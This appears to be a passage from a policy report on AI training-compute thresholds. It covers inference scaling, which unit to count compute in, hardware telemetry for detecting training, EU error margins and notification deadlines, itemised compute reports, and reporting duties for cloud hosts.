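Training thresholds assume that most of a model's ability is fixed before release. Inference scaling weakens this assumption by letting a model reason for longer, try a problem many times or work through many steps. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid expansion of this kind could break governance by training thresholds. He cites research in which ten times as much inference on a task often helped as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. As a rule of thumb, he suggests:

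effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model built on the laboratory's base used a hundred times the normal inference, or two orders of magnitude more, the formula would multiply the base's 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by 10^1.4, or about 25, for an effective 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The extra inference would not change the model's legal total.

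Ord reports, for example, that the final network of the Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without searching ahead, roughly the level of a human professional. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above any human. Search is unusually effective in Go, however, because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Ord warns against relying too heavily on his formula. Extra inference helps most with tasks that have checkable answers or take people a long time, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference. In early 2025 he noted that developers were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

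Ansari notes that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* also treats heavy inference as a way around training thresholds. Unlike reusing or fine-tuning a model, heavy inference requires no further training, so even a perfect record of training compute would not include it.

The proposals differ in how directly they would regulate inference. Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for all models, such as 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and adding a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would cover the laboratory's reasoning model. Because this plan doesn't count inference, a developer could still calculate before release whether its model is covered. But regulators would have to decide which kinds of training qualify, and if nearly every new model received such training, the lower figure would become the main threshold.

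Ansari would keep training thresholds as an initial filter and add controls on deployed models. The survey covers 20 possible mechanisms, including token counts for each request, limits on the rate of use and restrictions on what AI agents may do. According to the survey, some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none of the 20 is adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities that runs the servers itself.

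### Objections to counting inference

Ord objects to adding deployment compute to the existing thresholds mainly because those thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas the amount of inference depends on how people use those objects. Before a training run, a developer cannot know how long future customers will ask the model to work, and the same weights could be below the limit for one customer and above it for another.

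A running total of inference compute would mostly measure how much a model is used. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the reasoning model would reach 10^25 FLOP after 25 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion requests of 10,000 tokens each. A mediocre model in a popular app could pass such a threshold while a far more capable one with few customers stayed below it. Passing the threshold would also not make the next request any more dangerous.

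Anyone who downloads open weights can run them on their own machines, where no company counts the inference. Ansari treats such use as a gap in the controls that large providers offer. Ord's argument makes this gap somewhat less worrying for the most demanding uses, because if a model needs enormous amounts of inference to become dangerous, a person who downloads it still has to find and pay for the chips. The gap remains serious for harmful tasks that need only a few ordinary answers.

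There is also reason to doubt inference thresholds in general, because a short answer containing dangerous instructions can use less compute than a long summary of invoices. Monitoring customers to tell such requests apart raises privacy problems that a record of training runs does not.

### Request, customer, deployment or developer

A threshold on inference would need a unit, and the choice determines what the number means.

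| Unit | What the total would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Work done for one answer | Users can split a task into many requests |
| Customer | One account's use over a period | Harmless bulk work can take the most compute |
| Deployment | The most work a service allows on one task | The operator may not control the model |
| Developer | All use of a company's models | Popularity has little to do with capability |

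A research agent might solve one difficult problem by sending 1,000 requests to the reasoning model, each with 10,000 tokens. The whole task would take 4 × 10^18 FLOP, but each request would take only 4 × 10^15. A limit on compute per request that was low enough to cover this task would also cover many ordinary conversations about long documents.

A limit on each customer's compute would count the whole task. But an insurer that summarised a million files of 10,000 tokens each would use 4 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times as much, for routine office work. A user could also evade the limit by opening several accounts, so enforcement would depend on how well the host identified its customers.

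If the concern is what a model can do, a deployment is the most useful unit, meaning a model together with the tools, instructions and inference budget that a particular service gives it. Regulators could require the operator to test the model at the highest budget the service offers for one task, and again before raising that budget substantially. Nobody would have to add up use across customers, and a service would not face extra duties just because it was popular. The budget should include the full length of cached prompts, because otherwise an operator could make a task look smaller by caching its instructions.

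This approach works well when the laboratory runs the whole service. If another firm builds the research agent, the laboratory may see only separate requests, while the firm knows the full task but has no access to the weights. Ansari distinguishes the developer, the deployer and the user for this reason. The firm could test its own agent, and the laboratory could test the model with the largest inference budgets its customers are likely to use. If the weights are open, the laboratory can't restrict the budget, so its tests would have to allow for far more inference than its own service offers.

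## What developers and cloud hosts can measure and report

A counting rule only works if somebody has the facts needed to apply it. If a developer rents its chips, it knows some of those facts and its cloud host knows others.

| Fact | Developer | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint from which a run started | Yes | No |
| Samples generated and then discarded | Yes, if it kept logs | No |
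| Chips used, and for how long | Yes | Yes |
| Power drawn | Sometimes | Yes |
| Who the customer is | Yes | As far as it checks |
| Work on other hosts | Yes | No |
| Compute behind another company's weights | Only if disclosed | No |

Any rule that traces which earlier models a model was built from depends on the developer's records. Developers seldom publish compute figures, but Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to keep careful internal records of its compute use, because compute is expensive. Those records differ from company to company, and CSET found no generally accepted standard for them.

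The host's records are useful mainly as an independent check, so they are much less useful when the host and the developer belong to the same company.

### Chip-hours as an upper limit

Pre-training the base model takes about 4.7 million chip-hours on H100s. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 16.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, twice the 8.4 × 10^24 they actually performed. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent. A host that knew only the chip type and chip-hours could therefore estimate only that the run used between 3.4 and 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The upper end of that range roughly doubles if the chips might have used eight-bit numbers, which they process faster.

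Chip-hours also combine work on different models. All of the laboratory's computations together amount to 12.82 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 7.2 million chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation, which is not the total of any one model. The host also cannot always separate jobs that share a chip, because the standard utilisation reading covers the whole chip. A developer could run counted and uncounted work on separate machines, but this may slow training.

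For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise against counting rules that exclude particular techniques. The EU guidelines do exclude some, including recomputing activations and training reward models, so developers cannot calculate the required figure from chip-hours alone.

An upper limit on operations can still show that a training run is below a threshold. The student's own training takes about 400,000 chip-hours, enough for at most 1.44 × 10^24 operations. The host could confirm that this run was far below 10^25 without learning anything about the model's design, but it would not see inherited weights or data generated elsewhere.

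### Runs spread over several hosts

Suppose the laboratory trains its base model with one cloud host, and the other firm retrains it with another. The finished model's total training compute is over the European threshold, but neither host ran enough of the training to exceed the threshold on its own.

The second host might notice a 400-gigabyte file of weights arriving. The file's size depends on the number of parameters and their precision, so it would be the same whether the laboratory had trained on one trillion tokens or 20 trillion. The checkpoint therefore has to come with a statement of the compute used so far and the rule used to count it. A digital fingerprint of the file would let the recipient confirm that the statement belongs to those weights, but not that the compute figure is correct.

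A developer may also use several hosts, for example because no single host has enough available chips. A regulator could then add up the hosts' usage statements if they used the same units and identified the customer in the same way. CSET recommends a standard format and compares this to banking, where a company can combine its accounts at several banks into one set of books.

Customers might also split work across hosts or accounts to stay below a reporting limit. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that proposals for detecting such splitting rely on each host recognising training on its own chips.

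### Telling training from inference

Every modern Nvidia chip has built-in sensors that a host can read without slowing the customer's work. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It mislabelled about 3 per cent of non-training work as training, so a host checking 10,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag around 300. A flag would justify asking the customer about the job, but it would be weak evidence of a breach.

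This method suits a host that is checking a tenant, because the tenant doesn't control the sensors. A company that owns its chips could alter the readings before a regulator saw them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) therefore measured from outside, with a probe clamped around the power cables of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step in which the training program changes the model's weights. Both studies found that some ways of disguising a workload made it harder to detect, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

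A regulator could instead check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current an H200 GPU drew during permitted work, then flagged current that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a very small model (168 million parameters). The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, which an inspector would notice. But a contaminated recording could make the monitor miss training without warning.

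Fitting a probe to each of 10,000 chips would be laborious, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, consider using a single meter for a whole facility. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, which makes the facility's power use rise and fall. In simulations, their method for detecting this rhythm identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues have not tested it on measurements from a real facility, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger it.

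None of these methods counts operations or identifies the model being trained. They are also poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings all contain an optimiser update, and Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains one. If the laboratory generated the reasoning model's rollouts on separate chips, those chips would probably look as if they were serving customers. A regulator who counted only the chips labelled as training would then record 0.4 of the 1.2 × 10^24 operations in the model's further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable for regulation.

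### Error margins near the threshold

Under the European Commission's 30 per cent margin, if the reasoning model's compute is estimated at 9.6 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 to 12.5 × 10^24. If a provider reports anything from 7.7 to 14.3 × 10^24, the true figure could be on either side of the European threshold. The estimates for the base model, the assistant, the reasoning model, their merged version and the other firm's version of the base all fall within that range.

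The provider's estimate determines whether it has to notify, so the laboratory need not notify at 9.6 × 10^24 even though the true figure might be higher. The guidelines do not expressly require a central estimate. A provider that believed its total was between 9 and 12 × 10^24 might report 9.5 × 10^24, since the top of its range is less than 30 per cent above that. It would still have to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, which could reveal that it had chosen a low figure. The guidelines would be clearer if they required the provider's best central estimate and its range.

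Notifications state compute to two significant figures, so the merged model's 1.02 × 10^25 would appear as 1.0 × 10^25. A model exactly at the threshold, which the presumption does not cover, would appear the same. A model's status should depend on the unrounded estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum's 5 per cent allowance lets developers leave out small operations, such as adding bias terms or normalising a layer's outputs, even when they could count them. If these operations made up just under 5 per cent of the reasoning model's compute, a reported 9.6 × 10^24 would mean a total of almost 10.1 × 10^24. A developer near a threshold should therefore count the small operations too.

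The difference matters less for very large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The figures differ by about 6 per cent, but both are well above the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommend estimating compute from both the model's design and the hardware, then taking the harmonic mean:

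combined estimate = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two estimates. If they were 8 × 10^24 and 13 × 10^24, the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold, while the ordinary average would be 10.5 × 10^24. Because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate, it is a questionable choice for a rule meant to avoid missing capable models.

Comparing the two estimates can also expose false reports. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The comparison could therefore reveal a gross understatement but couldn't settle a case like the reasoning model's.

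### When the notice is due

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends.

Later decisions can also trigger the duty. Suppose the laboratory decided to extend the reasoning model's further training from 1.2 to 2.0 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 10.4 × 10^24. The two weeks would run from when it knew the model would cross the threshold, probably the day it committed to the longer run. Its 10,000 chips could perform the 0.4 × 10^24 operations needed to reach the threshold in less than a day. A monthly review of compute use could easily miss the two-week deadline.

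Erben and colleagues compare six possible moments for giving notice, from planning the data centre to finishing the run. Notice up to a year before training would give regulators plenty of time but very uncertain figures, while notice after training would be accurate but too late for prevention. They favour notice when the developer commits chips to pre-training, usually no more than two weeks before it starts. Continuous training has no such moment, so they would require notice when the developer commits to a training plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

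The notice must include the estimate and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues would also include the chips assigned to each phase, expected utilisation, dataset size, and the shortest and longest planned duration. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider.

### An itemised report for the reasoning model

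A single total doesn't show the choices behind it. Casper and colleagues propose that the developer report each activity separately, with its purpose, calculation, cost and compute. The developer would also explain any estimates, any use of open resources, and any claim that the work served only to reduce risks. Casper and colleagues compare the estimates to the "fair value" figures that companies use in financial accounts when an asset has no exact price.

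For the reasoning model, the core of such a report might look like this:

| Activity | Calculation | H100 chip-hours, millions | FLOP, 10^24 | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base | 6 × 200 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens | 4.72 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 200 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 0.45 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Training on rollouts and other examples | 6 × 200 billion parameters × 0.33 trillion tokens | 0.22 | 0.4 | Yes |
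| Discarded branch | Estimate from chip-hours | 0.84 | 1.5 | No, if only people learned from it |
| Total | | About 6.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 |

The chip-hours assume 50 per cent utilisation throughout. Generating rollouts often uses chips less fully, so the entry for rollouts could be higher. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the work in the table would cost roughly $9 million to $19 million.

A regulator could apply different counting rules to the same entries, for example by including or excluding the discarded branch. The base model's entry could also have its own reference number, which the assistant's report could cite so that a national statistician counts that entry only once.

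The host could then check the hours. It would have recorded about 7.2 million for all of the laboratory's work, of which the reasoning model's report covers 6.2 million. The remaining million went to the assistant, the generated dataset and the student. If the host had instead recorded 9 million, the laboratory would have to explain another 1.8 million. Those hours might come from serving customers, idle time or a run missing from the report.

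### Reporting duties on cloud hosts

The compute duties now in force under the AI Act and California's SB 53 fall on developers. The United States came closer to involving hosts under Executive Order 14110, which was in effect from October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for developers, and Rahman and Tajdari note that those above it also had to report their cybersecurity and risk management practices.

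According to Erben and colleagues, the order also provided for US cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules for these identity checks and reports.

The order's other infrastructure duty covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 101,000 H100s. This measures a cluster's capacity, not how much training its owner has done. The laboratory's 10,000 chips would be far below that level, although they can train a model close to the European threshold in three weeks.

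The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in 2025 and since rescinded, sought to control exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Casper and colleagues. A company sending a checkpoint abroad would have needed to know the checkpoint's training history, which a cloud host's billing records do not contain.

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2025, aimed to extend export controls to foreign users who reach restricted chips over the internet. Such controls determine who may use the chips, but a regulator would need separate reporting rules to learn how much compute went into a particular model.

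A cloud host could identify and report any customer that used more than about 2.8 million H100 chip-hours, the amount needed to perform 10^25 operations at peak speed. This limit would cover the laboratory's pre-training run. But the other firm needs only about 1.7 million chip-hours to add its 3.0 × 10^24 operations to the base model, so its version would cross the European threshold without its host noticing. To catch such cases, the host would also have to ask whether the customer was starting from existing weights.

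The EU would struggle to impose such duties on its own. Erben and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so enforcement would depend on applying EU law abroad or on cooperation with other governments. They suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their hosts for usage data as proof of compliance. An honest developer would have good reason to ask, particularly if its estimate was just below the threshold, but one with something to hide could choose not to. A voluntary scheme would therefore work better if the Commission gave less weight to estimates that no host had confirmed.

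### Confidentiality and cost

The information that makes a compute figure precise is often commercially sensitive. A competitor that knew a developer's architecture and dataset sizes could learn much about its methods. The number of chips and their running times usually reveal less, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates for regulation. But if a rule treats some techniques differently from others, the regulator still needs the developer's detailed records. It could inspect them in confidence and publish only the total.

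Outside measurement has its own security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks. A regulator's probe could therefore become a target for spies, and its recordings would need protection. Gargiulo and Kulp's method would also need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Software that inspects a chip's work in detail can slow that work down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method that adds between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to the running time, whereas the built-in sensors add essentially nothing.

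Even ordinary logs become unwieldy in very large runs. With 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so they would let developers submit average utilisation and total running time instead of a log for each chip. Developers would still have to keep the underlying records in case the Commission asked for them. The AI Act already protects whistleblowers who report breaches. This is a much cheaper safeguard, and whistleblowers can reveal runs that are missing from every report.

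Regulators could reserve the expensive checks for models with reported totals between 7.7 and 14.3 × 10^24 FLOP, where the 30 per cent margin could change the result, and for models where the developer's figures conflict with the host's records or the model's performance.
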